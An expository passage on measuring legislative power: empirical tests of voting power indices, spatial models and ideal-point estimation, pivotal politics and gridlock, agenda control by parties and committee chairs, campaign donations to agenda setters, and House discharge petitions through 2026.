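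One reason for the gap between laboratory results and real cabinets may be statistical. Parties with more seats usually have more ways to form a majority, so seats and pivotal power rise together. Fréchette and colleagues found that regressions on their laboratory data looked much like those on real governments, even though their subjects were not following Gamson's law. A close fit between seats and ministries therefore cannot show that seats, rather than pivotal power, determine who gets what. Dividing ministries also differs from dividing cash in a laboratory. Party leaders bargain with each other for years and must defend the result to their own members, which may make proportional shares easier to accept.

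### Decisive votes in elections

The tests so far concern prizes, but Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) examined influence, meaning how often a single vote could change an election result. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, they tested the coin-flip assumption behind the Penrose–Banzhaf index and Penrose's square-root rule.

In an election with n voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is about f/n, where f measures how densely likely results cluster around an even split. If voters flip coins, results move closer to 50% as the electorate grows, so f rises in proportion to √n and the chance falls only as 1/√n. If large elections are no closer than small ones, f stays constant and the chance falls as 1/n.

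Gelman and colleagues plotted the winning margin against the number of voters, n, for every state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, leaving out the District of Columbia. They fitted a curve in which the margin varies with n raised to some power. The best fit was a power of −0.16, compared with the −0.5 expected if votes were coin flips. Elections to Congress and state legislatures, and national elections in Europe, gave similar results. Across all the data, the power was about −0.1, so the chance of a decisive vote falls roughly as 1/n⁰·⁹. This means a voter in an electorate 100 times as large is about 63 times less likely to be decisive, rather than the 10 times expected from coin flips.

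To check the cause, they ran a simulation that shifted the presidential votes so that every year was a national tie and assigned congressional districts to states at random. This removed national, regional and state swings. The best-fitting power became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if voters flipped coins. The square-root rule fails in real elections because a recession or a scandal moves many voters at once.

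This is strong evidence against random voting as a description of electorates. It also undermines the argument for giving countries votes in proportion to the square root of their population, since Gelman and colleagues find that votes proportional to population are close to fair. Their data come from popular elections, however, so they don't establish how well the indices describe a council of 27 governments or a Senate of 100. The results also don't count against the Shapley–Shubik index, which gives each of n equal voters exactly 1/n.

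Defenders of the indices reply that a measure of a voting rule should ignore how people happen to vote. Leech argued that every voter has the right to choose either way, so an analyst should count every combination of votes equally. Felsenthal and Machover likewise defend the indices as general rules that make no reference to particular elections. Gelman and colleagues accept that aim but point out that a model can treat all voters alike without treating all combinations as equally likely, for example by letting people in the same area tend to vote the same way.

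Some specialists have moved toward that position. In *Mostly Sunny*, a survey of where research on the indices is heading, Kurz, Maaser and colleagues (2014) recommend allowing for agreement within a country when designing a two-stage voting system. The defence may still justify coin flips as a neutral standard for comparing constitutions, but it doesn't help a lobbyist, who needs a forecast.

### Bargaining over laws

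Most bills do not divide a sum of money, so it is harder to measure who gets what they want. Researchers usually compare the final text with what each government or party wanted. *How support from other member states affects influence in the council* (Staal, 2017) reports that agreement with other governments can matter as much as a state's own bargaining power. Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom regularly took positions against the majority. A small state that usually agrees with the majority can therefore get what it wants more often than its index suggests.

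In *Bargaining power in informal decision-making*, Haege counted the positions that governments expressed during Council negotiations and checked which ones entered the legal text. Larger states expressed more positions, and a position was more likely to enter the text when more governments supported it. The pattern was the same in informal and formal meetings.

A power index can still be useful as one input to a forecast. *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms* compares several models on the reforms made between 1997 and 2013 and finds the compromise model accurate and robust. This model predicts that the outcome will be an average of the members' positions, weighted by their power and how much they care about the issue. An index can supply the power weights, but a forecaster must still find out what each government wants and how much it cares.

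Bicchi, in *The predictors of party group bargaining success in the European Parliament* (2026), interviewed people about 31 legislative proposals from 2019 to 2024 and compared each party group's preferences with the position the Parliament adopted. That position tended to match the middle of the grand coalition, the alliance of large centrist groups, rather than the middle of the whole Parliament. Groups also did better when one of their members was the rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's report on a proposal. More united groups did worse, even though a bloc's power in any index comes from its members voting together. This last result could be fragile with only 31 proposals, but no index based on seats could show the advantage of having the rapporteur.

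### When the indices predict

The indices work best when disciplined blocs divide a fixed sum, each bloc wants as much as possible for itself, and any set of blocs with enough votes could plausibly form a coalition. Three parties sharing out a regional development fund come close to these conditions. Even in such cases, the laboratory results support using the indices to predict who gains from a change in the rules more than to predict how much anyone will get. Analysts still use them to study such changes. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), for example, calculates how new members would shift power in the Council.

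The best index also depends on the body. The Banzhaf index did not improve on the Shapley–Shubik index in explaining the EU budget. But according to work by Leech, the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest holder's actual influence in companies with a few large shareholders and many small ones. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites this work as its reason for using only the Banzhaf index. Someone choosing an index for a new body, without past results to check it against, could easily choose the wrong one.

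The requirement that any coalition could form is the hardest to meet in a legislature. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) warns that members who are pivotal on paper may have much less bargaining power if many of their winning coalitions could never form, and proposes giving more weight to coalitions whose members are compatible. Suppose a parliament votes on restricting gambling, and a small religious party could give either of two large parties a majority. A standard index treats both alliances as equally likely. But if one large party depends on casino towns for its seats, it is unlikely to back the restrictions, so the small party can realistically ally only with the other and has little bargaining power.

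## Who is pivotal once members' positions are known?

A power index counts every coalition that could pass a bill, including many that nobody expects to form. Spatial models of voting narrow the list by placing members and policies on a line and assuming that each member votes for the option closer to their own ideal point. In a chamber where all votes count equally, these models can identify one member as pivotal, which a power index cannot do.

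### The member in the middle

Suppose a five-member committee must decide how many millions to spend on a ferry service. Okafor's ideal point is 20, Lind's is 30, Marsh's is 45, Duarte's is 70 and Pell's is 90. Any figure above 45 loses to 45, because Okafor, Lind and Marsh prefer the lower one. Any figure below 45 also loses to 45, because Marsh, Duarte and Pell prefer the higher one. The ideal point of Marsh, the median member, therefore beats every alternative in a straight majority vote. The economist Duncan Black published this median voter result in 1948.

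Marsh's influence comes only from having two members on each side. If Pell wanted 500 instead of 90, the committee would still choose 45. Persuading Marsh to want 80 would move the committee's choice only to 70, because Duarte would then be the median member.

The result depends on each member having one favourite point and liking options less the further they are from it. Suppose three members are choosing between no bridge, a one-lane bridge and a two-lane bridge. The first prefers them in that order. The second wants one lane, then two, then none. The third wants two lanes but would rather have no bridge than a one-lane bridge. No bridge then beats one lane, one lane beats two, and two lanes beat no bridge, each by two votes to one. No member is the median, and the outcome depends on the order of the votes. Such a cycle can also occur when a bill covers several issues that divide members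 in different ways.

### Estimating positions from votes

No one can observe an ideal point, so analysts infer it from roll-call votes. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, set out a widely used method. Each vote is a choice between a policy that follows from "yes" and one that follows from "no". A member's satisfaction with a policy falls with the square of its distance from their ideal point, plus a random term for everything else that affects the vote. With one dimension, this gives:

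Probability that a member votes yes = Φ(βx − α)

Here x is the member's ideal point and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If y is the position of the "yes" policy, n is the position of the "no" policy and σ measures the size of the random term, then β = 2(y − n)/σ and α = (y² − n²)/σ. The cutpoint, α/β, lies halfway between the two policies, and a member located there is equally likely to vote either way.

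Suppose the status quo is at 0, the bill is at 1 and σ is 1, so β is 2 and α is 1. A member at 0 votes yes with probability 16%, a member at 0.5 with probability 50%, a member at 1 with probability 84%, and a member at 2 almost always.

Educational testers use the same equation, with students in place of legislators and questions in place of bills. They use exam results to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Legislative analysts also have to estimate values for the members and the bills together. In the Senate of 1997–1998, 534 votes were not unanimous, so there are 1,168 numbers to estimate, one for each of 100 senators and two for each vote. The computer starts from arbitrary values. It draws new values for the ideal points given the current values for the bills, then new values for the bills given the ideal points, and repeats this many times. The scale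 is arbitrary, so analysts usually set the average ideal point to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

NOMINATE, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed earlier, rests on the same idea. It replaces squared distance with a bell-shaped curve, so members barely distinguish between two policies that are very far from their own positions, and the standard version discards lopsided votes. The two methods usually agree. For the House of 1999–2000, Clinton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the two methods' estimates. Their model classified 89.9% of 444,326 individual votes correctly with a single dimension, although always guessing the winning side would also have scored well.

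A model can fit well overall and still leave the pivotal member uncertain. Clinton and colleagues calculated the probability that each senator in 1999–2000 held each pivotal rank. They were 98% sure that Susan Collins was the median. For the 60th senator from the left, whose vote could end a filibuster against a liberal bill, the most likely candidate was Ted Stevens at 41%, ahead of John Warner at 26% and Ben Nighthorse Campbell at 9%. Twenty-two senators could plausibly have been the one whose vote would complete a veto override, and none had more than a 12% chance. (They took this to be the 33rd senator from the left, but an override by the full Senate needs 67 votes, which makes it the 34th.) The position of each pivot on the scale was much clearer than the identity of the senator who held it. Clinton and colleagues point out that a lobbyist can therefore know where the pivots are without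 knowing who they are.

An ideal point also describes how a member votes, which is not always what the member wants. When Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party in 2001, the Democrats took control of the Senate and Tom Daschle became majority leader. Clinton and colleagues estimate that Daschle moved from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st, while Trent Lott, who lost the post, moved from about 77th to 97th. They suggest that majority leaders moderate their positions. Procedure may explain part of the shift, because majority leaders who lose a cloture vote often switch to "no" so that they can ask for another vote later.

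The selection of votes also matters. Gray and Jenkins (2022), in *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes*, point out that many recorded votes in Congress are symbolic, purely procedural or on bills with no chance of becoming law. A member may vote differently when a policy is at stake. Clinton (2012), in a review of roll-call research, used simulations to show how a non-random selection of votes can distort ideal points. Leaders create this kind of selection when they keep divisive bills off the floor, and no statistical method can recover how members would have voted on those bills.

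### Krehbiel's Pivotal Politics

*Pivotal Politics* (Krehbiel, 1998) combines ideal points with the voting thresholds of the US Congress. For example, the members of a Senate can be numbered 1 to 100 from left to right, with each member's number also serving as their ideal point.

A bill that moves policy to the right gains support from the right-hand end first, so member 41 casts the 60th vote for cloture. A bill that moves policy to the left gains support from the left-hand end first, so member 60 casts the 60th vote. These two members are the filibuster pivots. A right-leaning president vetoes moves to the left, so those bills need 67 votes to override the veto, and member 67, the veto pivot, casts the deciding vote. The gridlock interval then runs from 41 to 67. A left-leaning president vetoes moves to the right, so those bills need the support of member 34, and the interval runs from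 34 to 60.

These figures are for a president further from the centre than the veto pivot. A right-leaning president at 63 would sign some bills that member 67 opposes, so the interval would end at 63.

A status quo outside the interval can change, but how far depends on the pivot. In the standard version of the model, the median member, here number 50, proposes the bill and wants a policy as close to 50 as possible. The relevant pivot accepts only bills that are at least as close to their ideal point as the status quo is. The table shows six cases.

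| Status quo | President leans | Procedure | New policy | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Right | Ordinary | 62 | 67 |
| 90 | Right | Ordinary | 50 | None |
| 64 | Right | Ordinary | No change | None |
| 64 | Left | Ordinary | 56 | 60 |
| 64 | Left | Reconciliation | 50 | None |
| 35 | Right | Ordinary | 47 | 41 |

In the first case, member 67 is 5 away from the status quo and so accepts nothing further left than 62. The bill gets exactly 67 votes, so losing any one of them would defeat it. If the status quo is at 90, member 67 would accept a policy as far left as 44, so the median member gets their preferred policy, 50. Members 1 to 69 all support the bill, two more than an override needs, so no single member is pivotal.

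No one is pivotal in the third case either, because even the smallest move left from 64 gets only 63 votes against a veto, and an advocate would have to change four senators' minds to pass anything. Under a left-leaning president, the same policy can move to 56, and member 60 decides how far. Reconciliation rules out a filibuster, so the policy moves to 50 with at least five votes to spare. Whom to approach therefore differs across these three situations, even though the status quo is the same.

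Family leave shows the effect of a new president. Congress passed bills guaranteeing unpaid leave in 1990 and 1992, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed both. Majorities in both chambers already favoured the policy, and in 1992 the Senate voted to override, but the House fell short of two-thirds. President Bill Clinton signed a family leave law within weeks of taking office in 1993. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) uses family leave as its example of gridlock and adds that policy often moves a long way when it does change. This follows from the model, in which a status quo can change only if it is far from the centre.

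Krehbiel concluded that gridlock is normal even when one party controls Congress and the presidency, and that successful bills usually have large bipartisan majorities. Ending the filibuster would reduce gridlock in only one direction at a time. Under a right-leaning president, it would shrink the gridlock interval from 41–67 to about 50–67, helping bills that move policy right but not those that move it left. *Filibusted?* (2026), which models the change as a bargaining problem, also describes its effects as mixed.

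### Do parties change the picture?

Krehbiel's model has no parties. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that the majority party matters because its leaders control the agenda and block votes on issues that divide the party. Suppose the median member of the House is at 50 and the median member of the majority party is at 70. If current policy is at 80 and leaders allow a vote on it, the chamber will move it to 50. The party's median member is 10 away from 80 but 20 away from 50, so the leaders block the vote. They do the same whenever current policy is between 50 and 90.

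Political scientists have mostly tested these theories by checking whether Congress passes fewer important laws when the gridlock interval is wider. *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (Gray and Jenkins, 2017) reports that Krehbiel's core prediction of this kind has not found strong support. The prediction is hard to test because the number of laws also depends on how many status quos lie outside the interval, and nobody can observe where status quos lie.

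The political scientists David Brady and Craig Volden developed a theory similar to Krehbiel's around the same time. Their book *Revolving Gridlock* follows national policy from Carter to Clinton and attributes gridlock to members' preferences and supermajority rules. Such a history can show how the mechanism works on particular bills, but the analysts must judge where each status quo lay.

In *When Pivotal Politics Meets Partisan Politics*, Chiou and Rothenberg (2003) compared Krehbiel's model with versions that added parties. The best performer was the most extreme version, in which every member acts exactly like their party's median member. This is odd because members often vote against their party.

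Woon and Cook (2015), in *Competing Gridlock Models and Status Quo Policies*, identified a problem with earlier tests, which assumed that status quos are spread evenly along the line in every Congress. If a theory of gridlock is correct, each Congress moves some policies toward the centre, and the next Congress inherits them. Woon and Cook built this inheritance into their models, allowed outside shocks to move policies between Congresses, and fitted the models to counts of important laws from 1947 to 2000. The table gives the log-likelihood of four models from their *Supporting Information* (2015), where numbers closer to zero mean a better fit.

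| Model | Broad list of laws | Most prominent laws only |
|---|---|---|
| Pivots only | −155.5 | −83.0 |
| Pivots, and the majority party writes the proposals | −162.3 | −80.9 |
| Pivots, and the majority party can block proposals | −164.6 | −87.9 |
| Every member acts like the party's median member | −159.3 | −101.9 |

The model with only pivots best explained the broad list of laws. For the most prominent laws, the model in which the majority party also writes the proposals did slightly better, making the observed record about nine times as likely. The same two models ranked first when Woon and Cook changed how shocks worked. The model of perfect party discipline did badly on prominent laws partly because it wrongly predicts no gridlock when one party has a very large majority. Woon and Cook concluded that parties use their control of the agenda on highly salient bills and have less effect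 through pressure on members' votes. The data cover only 27 Congresses, so the ranking of close competitors could easily change.

Other researchers tried to locate status quos directly. Richman (2011), in *Parties, Pivots, and Policy*, measured them relative to legislators' preferences and found that parties and pivots together shape which policies stay in place. Clinton (2012), in *Congress, Lawmaking, and the Fair Labor Standards Act, 1971–2000*, followed the law that sets the national minimum wage and compared each attempted and successful change with what the main theories predict. The minimum wage suits this test because it is a number. Inflation also erodes its value every year, so the status quo drifts toward the low-wage end until, on Krehbiel's account, it leaves the gridlock interval and Congress can raise it.

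The least favourable evidence comes from *Lawmaking and Roll Calls* (Clinton 2007), which examines who voted with whom. If policies inside the gridlock interval never change, the members at its two ends (the pivots) should never be on opposite sides of a successful bill, so ideal points estimated only from successful final votes should be the same for both. Clinton found a gap between the pivots in every Senate from 1967 to 1989, ranging from 0.13 to 0.98 on a scale where the standard deviation is 1. In the House from 1967 to 2000, he found a gap of 0.44 to 0.79 between the chamber's median and the majority party's median, which counts against the party theory too.

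Clinton grants that perfect agreement is a high and perhaps unreasonable standard. Some votes that seemed to split the pivots may have involved a second issue, or members voting to impress constituents. Successful Senate bills in his data also averaged between 67 and 79 votes, roughly the majority Krehbiel expected. His results cast more doubt on attempts to name the decisive senator on a particular bill than on the general claim that supermajority rules make policy hard to change.

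### Whips and close votes

Party leaders try to change members' positions. Before an important vote, whips ask members privately how they intend to vote, and leaders use this whip count to see whose votes they still need. Researchers can compare the count with the later roll call to see which members changed sides. *Unbundling Polarization* (Canen, Kendall and Trebbi, 2018) uses whip counts from Congress for 1977 to 1986 to separate members' own preferences from party discipline.

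The theory behind their estimates resembles the pivot calculation. In Canen, Kendall and Trebbi's *Supplement to "Unbundling Polarization"* (2020), pressure takes effort, so a whip uses the least influence that secures a vote and gives up on members who would need more than a fixed maximum. If the status quo is at 64 under a left-leaning president, a bill at 50 would attract members 1 to 56 and leave member 57 indifferent. If whips can push a member by up to three places, they can also win members 58, 59 and 60 and end debate. The policy then moves to 50, whereas without pressure it would stop at 56. The whips don't pressure the 56 members who already agree or members beyond their reach.

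The roll call then records members 58 to 60 as supporters, which makes them look further left than they are. An outsider who relied on ideal points would mistake some of the most reluctant supporters for reliable ones. This error may be large. Canen, Kendall and Trebbi, in *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, estimate that party discipline accounted for about 65% of the polarization in roll-call voting in 2018.

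Analysts without whip counts can compare close votes with lopsided ones. Leaders have little reason to press members when the result is not in doubt, so lopsided votes should show members' own preferences. Snyder and Groseclose (1997), in *Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, estimated ideal points from lopsided votes and tested whether party membership still helped explain members' votes on close ones. It did in nearly every Congress from 1871 to 1995. In the post-war House, party membership helped explain votes especially often on procedural matters, such as adopting a bill's rule and cutting off debate, and on budgets, taxes and social security.

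Critics objected that lopsided votes reveal little about moderates, who nearly all vote with the winning side. Snyder and Groseclose (2001), in *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting*, replied that voting is random enough for moderates to join the losing side often. They added that their data include votes requiring a supermajority, on which an even split counts as lopsided but still separates moderates from each other.

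More fundamentally, the method can measure only the difference between the pressures on the two parties, and it cannot identify where the pressure comes from. Clinton and colleagues warn that activists or interest groups who lobby one party's members more than the other's would leave the same pattern in the votes as party pressure. An outside campaign aimed at a few marginal members of one party could therefore look like ordinary party discipline in the voting record.

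### Congress and the Bundestag in 2025

In July 2025 Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus held 47. With a Republican president, the gridlock interval ran from the 41st senator from the left, the seventh most conservative member of the Democratic caucus, to the 67th, the 20th Republican from the left. An ordinary Republican bill needed seven Democratic votes. Under reconciliation, with the vice president breaking ties, the 51st senator, the fourth Republican from the left, cast the deciding vote. The House had 432 members that month, 220 of them Republicans, and passing a bill took 217 votes if everyone voted. The deciding member there was also the fourth Republican from the left.

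The spatial model partly fit the vote on the tax and spending bill that month. Two of the four holdouts, Lisa Murkowski and Susan Collins, were among the most moderate Republican senators. But the model places members on a single line from left to right, and it doesn't account for a member at the far end who leaves the coalition. Rand Paul is well to the right of most of his party, and his opposition reduced the number of moderates that leaders could lose from three to two. In the House, the two Republicans who voted no were Brian Fitzpatrick, a moderate, and Thomas Massie, who objected that the bill would add to the deficit.

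Independent Voter News reports that Democrats will take control of the Senate in January 2027. Because the president will not change, the interval will still run from the 41st senator to the 67th, who will be a Republican.

In Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, by contrast, parties normally vote as blocs. The election of February 2025 gave 208 of the 630 seats to the conservative CDU/CSU, 152 to the far-right AfD, 120 to the Social Democrats, 85 to the Greens, 64 to the Left and one to a party representing the Danish minority. With the parties ordered from left to right, the median member belongs to the CDU/CSU, so that party is pivotal in the model. But the CDU/CSU refuses to govern with the AfD, and it formed a coalition with the Social Democrats that had 328 seats, 12 more than a majority. No single coalition member is pivotal if the others stay loyal, but 13 members voting against the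 coalition are enough to defeat it.

On May 6, 2025, the Bundestag voted on electing the CDU leader, Friedrich Merz, as chancellor. He needed 316 votes and got 310. At least 18 members of his own coalition did not vote for him. He won a second ballot the same day with 325. Both ballots were secret, so the coalition's leaders had to win back the missing votes without knowing for certain who had withheld them.

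## How much power lies with those who decide what is voted on?

After Friedrich Merz lost the first ballot for chancellor in 2025, the Bundestag needed a two-thirds majority to waive the usual waiting period and hold a second one the same day. His coalition had only 52% of the seats, so the timing depended on parties that opposed him. Power indices and spatial models take the vote as given, but in most legislatures someone first has to decide whether to hold it and which options members get.

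### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an agenda setter, an official such as a school superintendent who alone can propose a budget. Voters can accept or reject the proposal but cannot amend it, and if they reject it, the status quo stays in force.

Suppose a committee chair, Sorensen, has this power over a bill. On a scale from 0 to 100, her ideal point is 90 and the median member's is 50. If the status quo is 30, the median member is 20 away from it and will accept anything up to 70, so Sorensen proposes 70 and wins. If the status quo is 45, the most she can win is 55. If it is 10 or lower, she gets her own ideal point, 90. A status quo that is worse for the median member therefore gives her more power.

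If the status quo is 60, Sorensen gains nothing, because she wants more than 60 and the median member would accept only policies between 40 and 60.

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the theory on school budgets in Oregon. State law let each district spend a guaranteed amount without a referendum, based on what the district had spent in 1916. As long as the guaranteed amount is below what the median voter wants, the model predicts that a district with a smaller one will end up with a larger approved budget, because its voters would be choosing between a generous budget and a very poor school. Most voters could be better off if the board were free to levy some tax without asking them.

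When policies lie on a single line, Sorensen can never raise a policy that is already at 50 or above, but this limit can disappear when members divide money. Suppose Sorensen, Tan and Uddin have 40 points each. Sorensen proposes 69 for herself, 51 for Uddin and nothing for Tan, and Uddin votes yes. She then proposes 119 for herself, 1 for Tan and nothing for Uddin, and Tan votes yes.

A far-sighted Uddin would refuse the first offer. Even so, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that a setter who can make one proposal after another gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even when members foresee her later proposals. They assume, roughly, that every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Real chairs rarely have this much power, because other members can usually make proposals too.

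### Gatekeeping and amendments

In 1983 the economists Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay studied how a committee's gatekeeping depends on whether members can amend its bills. Under a closed rule, members must vote on the bill as written. Under an open rule, they can amend it freely, so in the one-dimensional model any bill that reaches the floor ends up at the median, 50. Sorensen knows this when she decides whether to release a bill.

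| Status quo | Policy under a closed rule | Policy under an open rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 50 |
| 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 (no vote) | 60 (no vote) |
| 98 | 90 | 98 (no vote) |

With a status quo of 60 and an open rule, Sorensen keeps the bill in committee because a vote would move policy from 30 away from her ideal point to 40 away. In the last row, she and most members want a lower figure than 98. She would propose 90, but under an open rule the floor would cut it to 50, so she proposes nothing and the figure stays at 98. Members can therefore get more bills out of a committee by giving up the right to amend them.

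In 1987 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued that committees get their power from the last stage of lawmaking, the conference committee, whose members came mostly from the committees that wrote the bill. If the status quo is 30 and the House amends Sorensen's bill down to 50, she can try to bring back 70 from the conference. If she succeeds, the House must accept 70 or keep 30. Members who expect this have less reason to amend her bill.

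The same year, Krehbiel objected that the chambers can avoid a conference, for example by sending amendments back and forth. Congress now seldom appoints conference committees, and party leaders usually negotiate the final text. If Shepsle and Weingast were right about the last stage, much of the power they described has passed from committees to leaders.

### Why a majority might want strong committees

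Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel proposed in 1987 that a chamber gives its committees privileges in return for information. Members often don't know what a bill will do. Suppose a ferry law could turn out 20 points higher or lower on the scale than its text suggests, and only a committee that studies the harbours can find out which. If the floor votes for 50, the median member's preferred policy, without that information, the result will be 30 or 70. If it accepts the committee's bill under a closed rule and gets 60 for certain, the median member ends up 10 away instead of 20. Under an open rule, the floor would use the committee's findings to move policy to 50, so the committee would have less reason to study the question or report honestly.

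On this view, a chair can't move policy far from what the majority wants, because the majority can take the privileges back. Curry's *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress* supports part of the argument. Curry interviewed congressional staff and collected every amendment offered on the House floor from 2005 to 2008. He concluded that committees still shape legislation through their expertise, even though leaders now often bypass the traditional committee process. If he is right, outsiders can gain influence by supplying the facts a committee relies on, without changing the chair's mind about anything else.

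### The majority party's power to block

Cox and McCubbins use the roll rate to test their theory of blocking by the majority party. A party's roll rate is the share of final-passage votes on which a bill passes even though most of the party's members vote against it. In their 2005 book *Setting the Agenda*, they found that the House majority's roll rate had usually been no more than a few percent since the late nineteenth century, while the minority's was several times higher.

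Krehbiel replied that a chamber where parties have no power could also produce a gap between the two parties' roll rates. Suppose status quos are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the chamber moves each one to 50, and nobody blocks anything. If the majority party's median member is at 60, most of that party will oppose a move to 50 only when the status quo is between 50 and 70. If the minority party's median member is at 25, most of that party will oppose every move from below 50. The majority's roll rate is then 20% and the minority's is 50%, without any agenda control.

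A majority roll rate close to zero is better evidence of blocking, since some existing policies should lie between 50 and 70. But it isn't conclusive, because earlier Congresses may already have moved most of those policies to the centre.

### What a chair is worth

Chairs usually have more seniority, and perhaps more skill, than other members, so simply comparing the two groups can't show what the position adds. Berry and Fowler, in *The power of committee chairs*, compared the same members before and after they gained a position. Senators on the Appropriations Committee, which handles federal spending bills, obtained twice as much earmarked money for local projects as other senators in the Congresses of 2007 to 2010. But senators who were about to join the committee were already getting just as much.

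Berry and Fowler extended the comparison to nearly all committees and nearly all federal spending and found that an ordinary seat had little effect. Even a seat on the Agriculture Committee brought no extra farm spending. But members who became chairs of Appropriations subcommittees got much more money in the area their subcommittee covered.

Berry and Fowler (2018), in *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs*, also looked at how far members' own bills advanced, how much campaign money they received and how much lobbyists who had once worked for them could earn. Ordinary committee seats again made little difference, while becoming a chair made a large one. Chairs decide which bills get hearings, so the progress of their own bills is partly automatic and can't show that they change other members' minds.

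The economist Brian Knight reached a different conclusion about ordinary committee seats in a 2005 study of proposal power, the ability to write the bill that others vote on. He found that members of the House transportation committee secured more project money for their districts than other members did in the highway bills of 1991 and 1998. The committee helped write the list of projects in those bills, which may explain why a seat was worth more there than in Berry and Fowler's averages.

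Campaign donations show which legislators companies consider worth reaching. *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?* (Fouirnaies 2017) uses 45,639 observations of state legislators from 1988 to 2012, each covering one legislator in one session. It applies a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in a legislator's donations after a promotion with the change among colleagues in the same chamber who were not promoted. The average legislator received 1.34% of the industry money given in the chamber.

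| Position gained | Rise in share of donations |
|---|---|
| Speaker or presiding officer | 1.75 points |
| Any party leadership post | 0.87 points |
| Any committee chair | 0.17 points |
| Chair of the committee that regulates the donor's sector | 0.94 points of that sector's donations |

Energy, finance and health companies gave more to the chair who regulated them and showed much less interest in other chairs. Speakers with more formal powers, such as choosing committee chairs, also gained more in donations. Fouirnaies argues that this pattern may explain why most studies of campaign money find little effect on roll-call votes. If donors persuade a chair to stop a bill, there is no vote to study. His data fit that explanation but can't prove it, because they show where the money went and not what it achieved.

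*How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2016) used similar state data to study ordinary members. Joining a committee raised donations from the industries it oversees by roughly 25%. A seat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, raised total interest-group donations by 25% to 36%, while a seat on a main budget committee added almost nothing. Gaining the power to appoint committee members raised donations by about 50%. But only 17 leaders gained or lost that power while keeping the same post, and the estimate from those cases alone is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

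*Money in Exile* (Powell and Grimmer, 2014) examines a different kind of change in Congress. When a party loses many seats in an election, some of its re-elected members lose their committee places. Businesses regulated by the committee then gave less to these members and more to newcomers from the other party. Partisan donors gave the displaced members more, presumably to help them win again. Since the members had not chosen to leave their committees, this is good evidence that business donors were paying for access to whoever held the committee seat.

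Kim and Phillips (2007) studied six changes of party control in state legislatures and found that the extra money went mainly to the new majority's ordinary members rather than to its leaders. Fouirnaies's result deserves more weight because he has far more cases and compares each legislator with their own past. Both studies are consistent with majority status being valuable to everyone in the party.

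### Getting around a gatekeeper

Senators can often attach a blocked proposal to another bill, because Senate rules usually let them offer amendments on unrelated subjects. House rules mostly forbid this, so House members who want to force a vote use a discharge petition. The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026) describes how it works:

1. After a bill has spent 30 legislative days in committee (usually days when the House meets), any member can file a petition with the Clerk of the House.
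2. Members sign in person while the House is in session. The Clerk publishes the names daily, and signers can withdraw until the petition has 218 signatures.
3. After seven more legislative days, any signer can announce a motion to take the bill away from the committee. The Speaker, who leads the House, must schedule it within two legislative days.
4. The House debates the motion for 20 minutes and votes. If the motion passes, the signers can bring up the bill.

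A discharge petition needs 218 signatures, a majority of all 435 House seats, even when some seats are vacant. With 432 members, 217 votes can pass a bill, but 217 signatures can't force a vote on it. Members can't offer the motion to discharge in the last six days of a session.

A committee facing a petition to take a bill away from it can make the petition pointless by approving the bill itself. Sponsors therefore usually write their own special rule, the resolution that sets the terms for debating a bill, and petition to take that rule from the Rules Committee. This lets them decide in advance whether anyone may offer amendments. Leaders can respond by proposing a competing rule or negotiating with the signers.

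Successful discharge petitions used to be rare. Exiled Policy's *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam* counts two from 2001 through 2022. Two petitions reached 218 signatures in 2023–2024, and four did in 2025. The main reason for the increase is the smaller majority. No Labels' *Why discharge petitions are gaining traction in today's House* calculates that if every Democrat signs, only four Republicans are needed to reach 218, compared with 24 at the start of President Trump's first term. The table lists the four petitions from 2025 and three from 2026.

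| Year | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Remote voting for new parents | The House set it aside for a compromise |
| 2025 | Government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein | The House passed a separate bill, which became law |
| 2025 | Union bargaining for federal workers | The House passed the bill |
| 2025 | Health insurance subsidies | The House passed the bill |
| 2026 | First contracts for new unions | Nine Republicans helped advance it in June |
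| 2026 | Pay for veterans injured in combat | The House scheduled votes for November 12 |
| 2026 | A second Epstein files bill | It reached 218 signatures on November 11 |

### What the last signers can win

When a petition has exactly 218 signatures, every signer is pivotal, but some signatures are much harder to get than others. *Dream Act Petition One Signature Away From Forcing a House Vote* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that in September 2026, a petition on protecting some undocumented immigrants from deportation had 217 signatures. Every Democrat had signed, along with three Republicans, so the last signature had to come from another Republican. That month Nancy Mace, a Republican, became the 218th signer of the veterans' petition. Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026) reports that the bill had wide support in both parties but had stalled for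 years over its cost of about $11 billion.

The order of signing can also be misleading. Lozano (2026) reports in *Epstein Files Bill Gets 218 Signatures, Clearing Path to House Vote* that the last two signers of the second Epstein petition were Democrats. The petition's Republican sponsor, Thomas Massie, had signed first, on August 31. His signature and those of the three other Republicans were the scarce ones, whenever they signed, because Democrats could be expected to sign anyway.

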